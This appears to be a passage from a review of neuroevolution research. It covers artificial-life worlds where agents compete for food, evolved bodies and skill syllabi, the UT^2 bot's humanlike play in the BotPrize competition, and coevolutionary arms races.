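The strategies that evolved were often very simple. In one world, whose edges wrapped around, the agents ran straight ahead at full speed, always trying to eat and mate, and bumped into enough food and partners to survive. In others they ran around the edge, where they met mates and the carcasses of earlier runners. In an early version where newborns' energy wasn't taken from their parents, agents stayed beside their parents and offspring, mating with, killing and eating one another. This behaviour became rare after Yaeger made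 parents supply the energy. The same behaviour still evolved when Yaeger removed the food from carcasses, so its main advantage was the supply of nearby mates.

None of these strategies required vision. In later versions, which encoded the networks differently, some agents slowed down when they reached food, sought it out and circled it, or followed other agents. Yaeger saw the seeking and following in only one simulation. Every world had energy costs and a risk of death, but agents evolved to use their eyes only where running blindly was not enough.

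### A food supply that agents can destroy

In *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*, Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023) built a grid world of 400 × 200 cells where food grows mainly next to other food. In the most fertile region, an empty cell beside food is about forty times as likely to grow food as one with no food nearby, so agents that eat all the food in a patch also lose its future harvests. This can lead to a tragedy of the commons, in which each agent gains by eating more but together they destroy the food supply.

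Each agent had a small neural network with 2,445 parameters and a memory of recent events. The network's weights did not change during the agent's life. The simulation ran for a million steps without a reset, which took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor. Hamon and colleagues describe populations of thousands, although the settings they list cap the population at 1,000.

An agent started with three units of energy, the most it could hold. It used 0.025 units per step and gained one from each item of food. It died after 200 steps without energy, or at the age of 650. To reproduce, it had to keep its energy above a threshold for 140 steps. If that threshold was zero, as it was for death, a newborn's reserves lasted 120 steps, so it had to eat at least once before it could reproduce. After that, one item every 40 steps was enough for a child every 140 steps, and eating more did not lead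 to more children. Surplus food was therefore much less useful than in the world of Taylor-Davies and colleagues, where an agent could use it to produce more offspring.

Food was plentiful at first, and agents that moved fast did well. The growing population then used up much of it. Over shorter periods, the numbers of agents and food items rose and fell in turn, like those of predators and prey. The population grew until it had eaten too much, then many agents died and the food grew back. Hamon and colleagues suggest that variety can emerge while food is plentiful, before competition becomes intense again.

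From about step 200,000, two ways of life existed side by side. Some agents travelled in mostly straight lines and ate what they came across. Others stayed beside a patch and ate only occasionally, which left the food time to spread. To find out whether these agents were adjusting their eating to the food around them, Hamon and colleagues put 50 evolved agents, one at a time, into small test worlds with different amounts of food. Neither the food nor the agents could multiply there. The researchers divided time into windows of 20 steps and measured greediness as

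G = (windows in which the agent ate) / (windows in which it could see food)

Nine of the 50 agents were significantly less greedy when food was plentiful than when it was scarce. At the 5% significance level used, two or three agents might have shown a significant difference by chance, so the restraint is probably real, but only a minority of agents showed it.

In another test, where the agents could reproduce, average consumption rose when newcomers appeared, then fell again as the group spread out. Hamon and colleagues concluded that agents become greedier under pressure from others. But these agents had no separate eating action and ate by moving onto food, so they may have eaten more simply because something made them move more.

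Three of the five runs collapsed, and restraint evolved in only one of the two that survived. In the other, the agents destroyed the patches, and most of them became travellers living on isolated items that grew at random. Even in the run with restraint, most of the map stayed bare.

Worlds like this need tuning before anything can evolve in them for long, and the tuning brings back some of the designer's influence. *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (2026) used a genetic algorithm to choose the settings for its world, where thinking also uses energy. The agents had no fitness function, but the algorithm scored each set of settings by the sum of all the agents' cubed lifetimes, so an agent that lived twice as long counted eight times as much.

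### Births and deaths that change the world

Restraint is puzzling because a greedier neighbour can eat whatever an agent leaves. Agents in Hamon and colleagues' world may have held back partly because surplus food brought no extra children, and partly because children appeared in the same cell as their parent, so uneaten food was likely to feed the agent's own descendants.

Taylor-Davies and colleagues tested a related idea by adding an action that transfers 20 units of energy to a neighbour. According to Hamilton's rule, a gene for such help spreads if

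rb > c

where *b* is the benefit to the recipient, *c* the cost to the giver and *r* how closely the two are related. Here *r* was close to 1 for parent and child, because a child's network was a slightly altered copy of its parent's. The researchers raised *b* by making infancy harder, for example by letting infants gain less energy from each plant. In runs where being fed did more to lengthen an infant's life, agents fed others more and favoured their own offspring more strongly. The benefit explained only about a quarter of the variation in the amount of feeding. The effect weakened when agents could not recognise their offspring, and weakened further when newborns appeared at random places on the map. Where children are born therefore affects which behaviour evolves, even though it looks like a minor detail of the simulation.

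Agents' deaths can also change where resources are found. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) simulated populations of over 60,000 agents that needed water, energy and biomass, the material for making offspring. The total biomass stayed constant, and a dead agent's biomass stayed where it died. In a world with a beach, agents that strayed onto land often failed to find their way back to the water. In one typical run, their deaths nearly doubled the uneaten biomass on land. Too little remained in the water to support the population, and the last agent died at around step 185,000.

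The same deposits were a rich source of food for an agent that could make the return trip. When Bejjani and colleagues gave agents a compass, some evolved to travel between water and land, and in one run these agents had cleared the beach by step 200,000. This behaviour appeared in all four runs at every world size from 256 × 256 cells upwards. It was less reliable in smaller worlds, where populations were more likely to die out first.

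### Crowding in place of food

Ge and Cheng (2026), in *Neuroevolution Arena*, limited their population through crowding. Each cell in their world has its own network and occupies one place on a 100 × 100 grid. Its energy use per step is

c = 0.05 × [1 + (max(0, p − 800)/130)²]

where *p* is the number of living cells. Up to 800 cells, everyone pays the base rate of 0.05. The rate doubles at 930 cells, and at 2,000 it is 86 times the base rate, or about 4.3 units per step. A newborn has 10 units.

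A cell dies when its energy reaches zero or its "hunger" reaches 150. Hunger rises by 1 per step, and faster in old age. It rises by another 10 per step if the cell has fewer than two similar neighbours, and by another 10 for each similar neighbour beyond six. An isolated cell therefore dies after about 16 steps unless its species is so small that the program subsidises it. With no food to find, cells gain energy mainly from their position among other cells and from combat, so "hunger" here measures age and poor position.

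Ge and Cheng used this world to compare three ways of changing and inheriting weights. In the first, all the weights evolved through crossover and mutation. In the mixed regime, only the first layer evolved this way, while the later layers learned during life from rewards for events such as reproducing or winning a fight. In the learning regime, every layer learned, and children received an average of their parents' weights. Children in both the mixed and learning regimes inherited much of what their parents had learned, but their output layer started afresh.

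Each regime had three training runs with a small network and three with a large one. Ge and Cheng then saved one network from each run, froze its weights and had copies of it compete with copies of others. The copies could still multiply and die, but could no longer learn or mutate. The table shows how many comparisons each type won out of 15.

| Regime | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
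| Evolution only | 11 | 2 |
| Evolution and learning | 9 | 5 |
| Learning in every layer | 9 | 9 |

During training, the small networks that learned had scored about twice as high as those that only evolved, on a measure combining lifetime, offspring and energy. That advantage did not carry over to the contests. The order of the regimes also appeared to reverse with network size, but the evidence is weak. Each pair of types was compared three times, once for each training run, and the same type won all three comparisons in only 4 of the 15 pairs, about as many as expected by chance.

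In a separate survival test, Ge and Cheng killed 97% of a population and gave the survivors 1,000 steps to grow to 5,000 cells. All 54 attempts failed, so the test could not rank the regimes. The crowding rule probably made the target very difficult, since at 5,000 cells energy use is over a thousand times the base rate, but populations of about that size did occur during training.

### Genesis: removing the fitness score on purpose

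Genesis is a platform for finding out what keeps evolution going after the experimenter removes the fitness function. *Genesis* (Sharma, 2026) reports the platform's main experiments, and *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness* (Sharma, 2026) adds details and results from later versions.

In the main experiments, a string of symbols called codons, not a neural network, determined whether each agent moved, secreted a chemical or did nothing, depending on its energy and the chemicals around it. Only later versions use neuroevolution. They evolve a small network, called a CPPN, that generates the weights of the agent's controller.

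A genome *G* of length |G| has a metabolic cost of

M(G) = α|G|^β

plus charges for particular features, with α = 0.005 and β = 1.5. A genome of length 100 costs 5, and one of length 200 costs 14.1. Doubling the length always multiplies this part of the cost by about 2.8. The program does not subtract the cost from a score. It rejects any offspring whose cost is above the current limit. If the limit were 10, for example, genomes of up to 158 codons would pass and longer ones would fail, ignoring the other charges. The formula looks like a price on length, but it acts as a cap.

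Two mechanisms keep the population alive. One adjusts the constraints to keep 70% to 90% of the population viable, and the other thins out dominant lineages and brings back archived genomes when variety falls. *The fitness function is the bug*, a forum post about the project, argues that neither is a hidden fitness function. But while Sharma has removed the single score, Genesis still selects survivors by Pareto dominance on qualities the designer chose: energy efficiency, resource acquisition and stability of interactions. An agent that acquires more resources and is otherwise equal therefore still has an advantage.

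In runs of 10,000 generations, Sharma first reduced an existing fitness signal to zero over 2,000 generations. In 7 of 12 runs, evolution stayed active, meaning that at least a tenth of genome changes lasted more than 500 generations. Without either of the two mechanisms, over 90% of runs failed. The complexity of behaviour, which Sharma estimated with a compression algorithm, levelled off in every successful run.

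The next experiment tested whether agents could exceed this limit by changing their surroundings. They could secrete a chemical that outlasted them. To isolate the chemical's effect, agents in the control runs used the same energy to secrete, but the program released no chemical. After ten runs of each kind, with 50,000 generations per run, the agents' action sequences were equally complex in both, and behavioural complexity had not grown in either.

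Later versions added CPPNs and protected new structures by sorting agents into species, as NEAT does. In one version, where the environments evolved too, the network grew from about 52 neurons to 467 over 5,000 generations. Agents with the larger network varied their actions more and used energy more efficiently. When the network was capped at 52 neurons, progress stopped around generation 1,200. All these tests used a single random seed, though. The large network also performed just as well after losing up to 80% of its connections, which Sharma interprets as a sign that its functions are spread across the network. It could equally mean that much of the growth was redundant.

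Sharma's stricter test for open-ended growth requires the complexity of behaviour to keep rising. No experiment in *Genesis* passed it.

### Does survival keep making agents more complex?

*Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Taylor, 2015) informally describes open-ended evolution as the continued appearance of new, surprising and sometimes more complex organisms. Taylor concludes from sixty years of research on digital organisms that variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction are not enough to produce it. Open-ended evolution still has no agreed definition, as *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) notes, and different measures can lead to different conclusions.

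Mark Bedau's evolutionary activity statistics are one such measure. As *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* explains, they track how abundant each species is and for how long, minus what would be expected without adaptation. The fossil record shows the most open-ended class of behaviour on this measure, while the artificial worlds Echo and Tierra do not. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) also points out that researchers can collect statistics only on kinds of things they have specified in advance, so an entirely new kind of organism might not register.

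A more direct approach is to measure the complexity of agents' networks with selection switched on and off. Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns (2011), in *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity*, did this in Polyworld, using

C = H(X) − Σ H(xᵢ | the other neurons)

Here H(X) is the information, in bits, in the activity of all the neurons together. Each subtracted term is the information in one neuron's activity that cannot be predicted from the others. For three neurons that are each on half the time, C = 3 − 3 = 0 if they are independent. If all three always do the same thing, C = 1 − 0 = 1. If two are independent and the third is on when exactly one of them is on, C = 2 − 0 = 2. The measure is high when neurons do different things but still depend on one another.

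Yaeger and colleagues ran ten normal simulations and recorded every birth and death. They then repeated each one with births and deaths at the same moments, but chose at random which agents reproduced and which died. The population size and the amount of mutation stayed comparable, but behaviour no longer affected who reproduced.

Over roughly the first 4,000 steps, complexity rose significantly faster with selection than with random drift. The starting agents could not sustain their numbers, so they had to improve or die out. Complexity in the selected populations then levelled off, and by about step 7,000 the drifting populations had overtaken them. In seven of the ten runs with selection, complexity stayed roughly level until the runs ended at step 30,000, after about 400 generations. Yaeger and colleagues' explanation is that evolution had found a "good enough" solution, and selection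 then held complexity steady because most changes to that solution were harmful.

The overtaking shows that networks can become more complex without any benefit to the agents, so a growing neuron count, like the one in Genesis, needs to be compared with random drift. Selecting directly for complexity raised C to about three times its usual level, but this did not help the agents either, and they mostly spun around.

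These results are evidence against the idea that needing to find food and survive will keep making agents more intelligent. In Polyworld, it did so only until the population could support itself. But complexity rose again after step 20,000 in three of the ten runs, apparently because a better strategy had appeared. The world was also deliberately simple, and Yaeger and colleagues expected richer worlds to favour more complex networks, though they had not tested this.

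*Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros and Stanley, 2014) proposes four conditions for a richer world. As summarised in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), individuals must meet a minimal criterion to reproduce, their evolution must create new ways of meeting it, they must decide for themselves how to interact with the world, and their encoding must not limit how complex they can become. Most food worlds meet the first condition easily, but the second only with difficulty. An agent that gets better at eating plants leaves fewer plants, but it does not usually create a new way to survive and reproduce. One exception is the biomass that stranded agents left on the beach, which a new behaviour evolved to exploit. The chemical in Genesis changed the surroundings without making any new behaviour worthwhile.

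The strongest counterexample to the plateau is Geb, a world of evolving neural networks with no designer-specified fitness function. Channon reported that it was the first autonomous artificial system to pass Bedau and Packard's test, then identified two weaknesses in the test. Channon (2006) revised the test in *Unbounded evolutionary dynamics in a system of agents*, and Geb still passed. In *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb*, Channon later concluded that the complexity of the most complex individuals increases indefinitely as the world grows and the limit on neurons rises. Complexity may still have a ceiling in a world of fixed size. Selection in Geb comes mainly from the other organisms, so what an organism needs to succeed changes as the others change.

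## Limits on the body, the senses and reflexes

In most of the food worlds, an agent is little more than a position on a map, which the program changes to move it. In a simulation with physics, a network can only send signals to motors, and the effect of those signals depends on the body. A signal that swings a short leg forward may topple a creature with a long one. The body therefore rules out many ways of moving, but a well-shaped body can also provide some of the control that the network would otherwise have to supply.

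### Sims's block creatures

The computer-graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved bodies and networks together in *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (1994). Each creature was a set of rigid blocks connected by joints. A physics simulator computed its movement under gravity and friction on land, or against fluid resistance when Sims was evolving swimmers. Sensors measured joint angles, contact and the direction of a light. Neurons processed these signals, and their outputs turned the joints.

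Each entry in the genotype described the size, joint and small neural circuit of one kind of block. Links between entries specified which blocks attached where, and could repeat, shrink or mirror a part. A short genotype could therefore build a long tail or several pairs of legs. Every copy of a leg came with a copy of its circuit, so a single mutation could lengthen all the legs or change how they all swung.

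Sims also made the maximum force at a joint proportional to the cross-section of the blocks it connected, much as a thicker muscle pulls harder. Doubling every dimension of a creature made its joints four times as strong but its body eight times as heavy. This halved its strength relative to its weight, so evolution could not make a walker faster just by making it bigger.

A typical run had 300 creatures per generation, and the fittest fifth survived to reproduce. A hundred generations took about three hours on a supercomputer with 32 processors. Fitness was measured by speed, jump height or progress towards a light. Nobody specified a gait, but the creatures paddled, wriggled and crawled much like animals. They were subject to some of the same mechanics as animals, at least when their movement didn't rely on errors in the simulator.

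When body and network evolve together, a mutation that adds a useful leg also changes the effect of the signals the network already sends. The creature may stumble and be eliminated from the population before its network has had time to adjust. NEAT protects new neurons from the same problem by dividing the population into species.

### One skill at a time

Sims's creatures could follow a light, but creatures that switch between several behaviours and choose the right one proved much harder to evolve. In 2013, Dan Lessin, Don Fussell and Miikkulainen dealt with this by evolving skills according to a syllabus, a sequence in which each skill builds on earlier ones. Their creatures had muscles attached across the joints and could sense attractive and threatening targets.

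The method starts with a basic skill such as moving forward as fast as possible. Once a creature has evolved it, the program freezes the part of the network responsible and adds a trigger neuron that switches the whole skill on or off. Later evolution can use the skill through its trigger but cannot damage it. The program evolves more skills in the same way until there are enough to combine. A network for reaching a target, for example, only has to switch "turn left", "turn right" and "move forward" on at the right times, without controlling any muscles directly. The program freezes this network too, gives it a trigger, and goes on to the next level. Another mechanism settles conflicts when two skills are active at once.

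| Level | Skills | What they combine |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Move forward, turn left or right, strike the ground | Muscles and joints |
| First | Turn towards a target, turn away from it, move to it | Turning and moving forward |
| Second | Attack | Moving to a target and striking |
| Second | Retreat | Turning away and moving forward |
| Third | Fight or flight | Attack and retreat |

The lecture slides *Neuroevolution Under Constraints* place Sims's light-following creatures at the first level and describe attack as going beyond what Sims and others had achieved. According to the slides, people built the syllabus by hand.

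A hypothetical calculation shows how much intermediate goals can help. Suppose a behaviour needs six skills, and one random variation in a thousand gets any given skill right. Evolving the skills one after another would take about 6,000 trials. If a creature were rewarded only once it had all six, the search would take about 1,000⁶ trials, or a billion billion. The true difference is smaller, because real skills are not independent and partial success is usually rewarded. But a person who supplies the right intermediate goals has still solved a large part of the problem.

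At the top of the syllabus, evolution had little left to find. Fight or flight requires a network that turns on "retreat" when the target is threatening and "attack" when it is attractive. A connection from each sensor to the matching trigger would be enough. The syllabus's designers had already decided that the creature should have these two responses.

Evolution had much more freedom in low-level skills such as moving and striking, and the results varied widely. Some creatures walked rhythmically on several legs. One consisted of two blocks and jumped forward by shaking one of them up and down. A creature with heavy blocks on its sides struck the ground by jumping and landing hard, while another used a long arm. Differences in body explain this variety, because each solution suits the creature that uses it, but they do not explain why all the creatures ended up fighting and fleeing.

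The 2013 method also involved less body-brain co-evolution than its name suggests, because the skeleton evolved only for the first skill and stayed fixed for later ones. In 2014, Lessin, Fussell and Miikkulainen changed the method so that the whole body could keep adapting to later skills. The creatures became more varied and performed better. Both versions used a syllabus, so this is evidence that letting the body keep evolving helped.

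### Bodies that make learning easier

In *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution* (2021), Agrim Gupta and colleagues evolved only the body. Each new body began with an untrained network, which learned to control it by reinforcement learning over 5 million simulation steps. Offspring inherited a mutated copy of the parent's body but nothing the parent had learned, so a new leg did not have to work with a controller inherited from the parent.

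Each run started with 576 bodies built from a head and jointed limbs. The program repeatedly compared four randomly chosen bodies, let the best one reproduce and removed the oldest bodies from the population. A run covered about ten generations and 4,000 bodies, or 20 billion steps of simulated experience. Some populations evolved on flat ground and others on hills, steps and rubble. A third group also had to push a box to a goal across uneven ground.

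Gupta and colleagues then took the best bodies from each world and trained new networks to control them in eight new tasks, such as climbing a slope or avoiding obstacles. The networks generally learned these tasks better in bodies from the most demanding world than in bodies from flat ground. Since every network started from scratch, the advantage had to come from the body's shape. After about ten generations, bodies also needed roughly half as much training as their earliest ancestors to reach the same performance, although selection was based only on performance at the end of training. Gupta and colleagues attribute the faster learning to bodies that were more stable and used energy more efficiently.

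These experiments support the strong form of Miikkulainen's thesis better than the syllabus experiments do, because a more demanding world produced more capable agents without anyone specifying the intermediate steps. However, some of the new tasks resembled the world where the winners had evolved. A body selected for pushing a box over rough ground, for example, has an obvious advantage at pushing one up a slope.

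A later study suggests that such bodies can also evolve without varied terrain. Gupta and colleagues had changed the terrain and kept the search method the same, but Jeon, Eftekhar and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Functions, Divergent Forms*, changed the search method and used only flat ground. They searched the same space of possible bodies, but grouped similar ones and trained one shared controller for each group, which let them try 780 times as many designs with 78% fewer simulation steps. The search also deliberately kept different kinds of body, including four-legged walkers, crabs and spinners. The resulting bodies did better on unfamiliar tasks than those from earlier methods, with about twice the reward for pushing a box up a slope. Keeping a variety of bodies in the search may therefore partly substitute for varying the terrain.

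### A Turing test for shooting games

None of these experiments measured whether the creatures seemed lifelike to people who didn't know how they had been made. People easily see fear in a block creature that runs from a threat, particularly if they have just watched it evolve. BotPrize, an annual competition that began in 2008, tested this kind of impression under blind conditions.

Philip Hingston, the organiser, described the idea in *A Turing Test for Computer Game Bots* (2009). In Alan Turing's original test, a judge converses in writing with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. BotPrize replaced the conversation with *Unreal Tournament 2004*, a shooting game in which players collect weapons and kill one another for points in a three-dimensional arena. Players don't need to talk, so a bot has to seem human through how it moves, aims and reacts.

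In the first two years, each match had one judge, one bot and one other person. From 2010, several people and bots played together, and everyone carried a judging gun. It had two firing modes, one for opponents the shooter believed to be bots and one for those believed to be human. A correct judgement killed the opponent and earned 10 points, while a wrong one killed the shooter and cost 10. A player could judge each opponent only once. A player's humanness rating was

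H = 100 × (judgements of "human") / (all judgements)

and a bot had to exceed 50% to win the grand prize.

The University of Texas at Austin entered a bot called UT^2, short for "University of Texas in *Unreal Tournament*", which came second in 2010. According to the vote counts that Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen presented in *Botprize 2010*, the human judges took UT^2 for a person in 9 of 33 judgements (27.3%) and the winner, Conscious-Robots, in 14 of 44. One of the game's built-in bots also took part and scored 35.4%, higher than every entrant. The seven human players scored between 35.5% and 80%, and only two of them were above 50%.

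### How UT^2 fought

The UT^2 bot had a list of eleven modules in order of priority. Many times a second, it went down the list and ran the first module whose conditions were met. Getting unstuck came first, followed by tasks such as picking up dropped weapons, judging opponents and watching them from a distance. The evolved network controlled only the battle module, which was eighth, but that module was still important because most encounters with other players happened in combat.

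The team grew this network from one with no hidden neurons, using mutations like those in NEAT, and chose parents with NSGA-II. In *UT^2*, Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen used three objectives for the 2011 version: maximize damage dealt, minimize damage received, and minimize collisions with walls. The bot evolved in a small arena against the game's built-in bots, so that it spent most of its time fighting. None of the objectives measured resemblance to a human player.

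The network had separate outputs for approaching the opponent, retreating, circling left, circling right, standing still and going to the nearest item. The bot took the action with the highest output unless a filter prevented it. Suppose the outputs are 0.9 for retreating, 0.6 for circling left and 0.2 for standing still. If there is a wall directly behind the bot, a filter forbids retreating, so the bot circles left. Other filters prevented the bot from standing still under threat at close range or going after items it did not need. Some rules forced an action regardless of the outputs.

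A separate rule limited the bot's aim with weapons that hit instantly by adding a random error to the opponent's position. The possible error grew with the distance between the two players and with their relative speed, so movement added no error when they ran side by side at the same speed.

The 2010 bot already had limited aim and several of the filters. Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen's chapter *Human-Like Combat Behaviour via Multiobjective Neuroevolution* (2012) explains why the researchers set the limits before evolution began. A bot with perfect aim loses nothing by running while it snipes, but if running spoils its aim, selection favours bots that stop to shoot, as people do. This is a strong argument for using constraints to explain behaviour, because one plausible limit can account for a habit that nobody programmed.

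In the 2011 version, however, one of the new rules forced the bot to stand still when sniping from a distance or from high ground. Standing still was supposed to result from the bot's limited aim. Because the program now required it, nobody can tell from watching this version whether it would have evolved.

The network also controlled only part of the bot's combat behaviour. The bot chose its weapon from a fixed table indexed by distance. In 2010 the network controlled when the bot started shooting, but once the bot was firing an automatic weapon, it kept firing for as long as it had a target. With most weapons that have to charge up before firing, the bot released the shot at random, with a probability of 25% at each step. In 2011 the researchers removed the decision to shoot from the network, and the bot generally fired whenever it had a target. In their 2012 slides, *UT^2*, Schrum, Karpov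 and Miikkulainen describe the final combat behaviour as "highly constrained" and list only movement and jumping as outputs of the network.

### Senses that people do not have, and some they do

Limits make a bot more human only if people share them. The programming interface that entrants used to control their bots imposed several limits that human players don't have. In 2010, bots could not see the explosive slime that one weapon leaves on the ground, or the flash of lightning that shows a human player where a shot came from, and they could not use the sniper rifle's scope.

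UT^2 was missing even more, because 23 of its 2010 network's 57 inputs always read zero during the competition. Of these sensors, 22 measured the distance to walls, floors and ceilings, and one detected a player in the crosshairs. The researchers discovered afterward that BotPrize's version of the interface had disabled them. Schrum and colleagues later found the network colliding with walls about as often as a bot that chose its actions at random.

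The game's built-in bots did not use this interface. They had better access to what was happening and could act with less delay, which may be one reason they seemed more human than the competitors. In 2012, Schrum and colleagues still described the built-in bots as the most human and asked whether the interface was holding back progress.

It was also hard to know which limits people have. The fitness function penalized collisions with walls because the designers thought them typical of bots, but their 2012 slides allowed collisions during exploration because people bump into walls too. The team interviewed judges to find out how they recognized bots, but according to *Neuroevolution Under Constraints*, the judges did not understand their own expertise. Some confidently explained why they had judged an opponent to be a bot when they had actually judged it to be human.

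### From 27% to 52%

In September 2012, two bots passed the 50% threshold for the first time. *BotPrize 2012 Champion* (Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen) lists UT^2 at 51.9%, from 27 judgements, and the other winner, MirrorBot, at 52.2%, from 23. The next bot scored 36.0%. The human players averaged 40%, according to UT Austin News' *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing's Centenary* (2012).

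These percentages correspond to 14 judgements out of 27 and 12 out of 23. If one judge had decided differently about each bot, the bots would have scored 48.1% and 47.8%, and neither would have won the grand prize. A standard 95% interval for UT^2's rating is about 34% to 69%, which includes the human average.

Miikkulainen told UT Austin News that the result was "not a fluke", and there is some evidence for this. UT^2 had recently won another contest, at the IEEE World Congress on Computational Intelligence, where it was taken for human more often than half the people were. Two bots with very different designs were also far ahead of the rest. This evidence makes it likely that UT^2 had become more convincing, but not that it was more human than the average person.

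The comparison with 2010 is also complicated because the seven people's ratings averaged 50% that year, ten percentage points higher than in 2012. The judging game may also have kept people's ratings low in both years. Schrum and colleagues pointed out that people could benefit from pretending to be bots, because an opponent who misjudged them died and lost 10 points, while they survived. This pretence can partly explain why a bot is rated more human than the people.

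Ratings changed again when the organisers changed the test. Polceanu, Mora and colleagues report in *The Believability Gene in Virtual Bots* that MirrorBot entered the 2014 competition unchanged. The new score averaged judgements made during play with those of outside observers. MirrorBot won with 46.7% but missed the 50% threshold, as did all four human players, whose ratings ranged from 37.1% to 49.7%. During play, judges rated people as human only 16.6% of the time and bots as human 12.8% of the time, while outside observers gave averages of 68.0% for people and 63.6% for bots. One arena had low gravity, so everyone glided through the air and even the human players looked like bots. Polceanu and colleagues therefore recommend comparing bots with the people in the same test instead of using a fixed threshold.

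### What made the bot seem human?

The university published two different explanations of UT^2's success within a month. In the computer science department's report on the earlier contest, *UT^2 Game Bot Judged More Human Than Human* (2012), Miikkulainen explained that a network "evolved to be good also acted much like humans do". The team therefore did not need a second objective that rewarded similarity to recordings of human play. Three weeks later, Schrum told UT Austin News that a bot evolved only to eliminate enemies would develop perfect aim, "which is not very human-like", so the team had limited its accuracy. Miikkulainen's later textbook gives the same explanation as Schrum. It describes bots evolved for their game score as too effective and repetitive to seem human until the researchers imposed constraints.

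The two explanations can both be true. The team developed its networks with the filters and the limits on aim already in place, so "evolved to be good" meant good under those limits. Miikkulainen was comparing evolving for performance with evolving to imitate people, not evolution with and without constraints.

The bot's history is a bigger problem for the textbook's account. UT^2 already had limited aim and filtered actions in 2010, when its rating was 27.3%, so the introduction of these constraints does not explain the later rise to 51.9%. The researchers later added more filters, which may have contributed, but they also evolved a new network with different objectives, improved the bot's navigation and added a module for watching other players.

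*Neuroevolution Under Constraints* lists limits on accuracy, reaction time and multitasking. But the team's 2011 paper and 2012 poster describe no added reaction delay, and the bot could move, jump and shoot at the same time. MirrorBot did delay its copied movements to match the time people need to react to what they see.

Much of UT^2's behaviour was copied from people or written by hand rather than evolved. It explored the arenas mainly by replaying recorded paths of human players, which is why its movement could look human. The team recorded people exploring alone so that the paths wouldn't include the erratic dodging of combat. Hand-written rules determined when the bot would break off a fight for an important item, when it would judge someone, and when it would stand back and watch. Schrum and colleagues also wrote the combat filters by hand, based on their own knowledge of what people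 consider typical of humans and bots. Unlike a limit on aim, such a filter directly prevents the bot from doing something that looks wrong.

The designers also selected for human-likeness when they chose the network for the 2010 competition. They and two volunteers played matches against the three highest-scoring networks, using the judging gun, and the network rated most human was entered. Two of the four people voting had helped program the bot.

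MirrorBot had no evolved combat network, but it was rated slightly higher than UT^2. When it met a player who wasn't attacking, it recorded that player's movements, jumps and choice of weapon, and repeated them a moment later with the directions reversed. *MirrorBot* (Polceanu, 2013) argues that this mirroring helped make the bot seem human. Otherwise, the bot followed rules its creator had spent a long time adjusting. So evolution under human limits was not necessary to pass the test, although it may still have helped UT^2.

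The published tests of UT^2 do not separate these causes. One test compared versions of the bot with and without the human recordings, over ten runs of each. The version that used the recordings both to explore and to get unstuck generally spent the least time stuck. The researchers also thought it looked the most human, but they judged that by watching it themselves.

In the other test, Schrum and colleagues replaced the evolved network's outputs with random numbers and left the rest of the bot unchanged. Over 30 matches in each of three arenas, the evolved bot dealt significantly more damage and scored higher. It also received more damage in every arena, because the team had chosen an aggressive network. Evolution had clearly improved the bot's fighting, but the test did not measure how human either version seemed. It therefore cannot show whether the evolved network made the bot more convincing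 to judges than the filters, recordings and scripts would have made it on their own.

A proper test would enter several versions of the bot in the same competition. One would have the complete system, another would have an evolved network without limits on aim or action, and a third would keep the limits but make random choices in combat. Others could omit the recordings. The test would need about 150 judgements of each version, more than five times as many as UT^2 received in 2012, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between UT^2 and the third-placed bot that year.

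## How evolving opponents drive each other to new behaviour

UT^2's combat network evolved against the game's built-in bots, which stayed the same as it improved. Animals' enemies also evolve, and *Arms races between and within species* (Dawkins and Krebs, 1979) describes how this can escalate into an arms race if each side keeps adapting to the other. An adaptation in predators changes which prey survive, the prey evolve a counter-adaptation, and this changes which predators get enough to eat.

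The two sides may evolve at different speeds. A rabbit that loses a chase dies, while a fox that loses one only misses a meal, so selection may be stronger on the rabbit. Dawkins and Krebs called this the life-dinner principle. They also listed several ways an arms race can end. One side may drive the other extinct, or reach its optimum and so keep the other from reaching its own. The two sides may also settle into a stable arrangement, as flowers and bees can, or cycle indefinitely.

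### Why an improving opponent is a useful test

Suppose a network with skill *s* beats an opponent with skill *o* with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s − o)))

and selection has to tell apart two networks with skills 1 and 2. Against an opponent of skill 1.5, they win 38% and 62% of their games, so the better one usually scores higher even in a short series. Against an opponent of skill 6, they win 0.7% and 1.8%. Against one of skill −3, they win 98.2% and 99.3%. With an opponent that is much too strong or much too weak, the two networks get nearly the same score in two dozen games, and luck mostly decides which one reproduces.

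A fixed opponent is therefore a good test only while the population is near its level. A second population that improves at about the same pace remains a useful test for much longer. It also removes the need for a hand-written syllabus of intermediate skills, like the one Lessin, Fussell and Miikkulainen wrote for their virtual creatures. The textbook chapter *Neuroevolution of Collective Systems* compares this to self-play, in which a program improves by playing against itself. An early example is Blondie24, which evolved neural networks for checkers and reached expert level without any built-in expert knowledge.

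But a new task isn't always a harder one. If predators switch from blocking the left to blocking the right, prey can escape by swerving left, as they did before. *MatrixWorld* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2023) makes this point in a survey of arms races between learning agents, and adds that the environment limits how far an arms race can go. For example, predators and prey can't evolve to use tools in a world without any, however many generations they compete.

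*Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025) tested whether an opponent has to keep changing to drive new behaviour, using attackers and defenders that adapted by reinforcement learning rather than evolution. When one side stopped adapting, the other soon stopped developing new strategies. But the paper describes normal training as a continuous cycle in which attackers flank, defenders spread out in response, and attackers then change formation. The experiment is therefore evidence that an adapting opponent keeps strategies changing, but not that the strategies keep getting better.

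### Two populations that test each other

Stanley and Miikkulainen (2004), in *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification*, studied an arms race between networks that grow. They used NEAT to breed two populations, with the following procedure:

1. The program creates two populations of 256 networks, none of which has hidden neurons.
2. It tests each network against 12 opponents. Four are the champions of the other population's best species, and eight come at random from a "hall of fame" of past champions.
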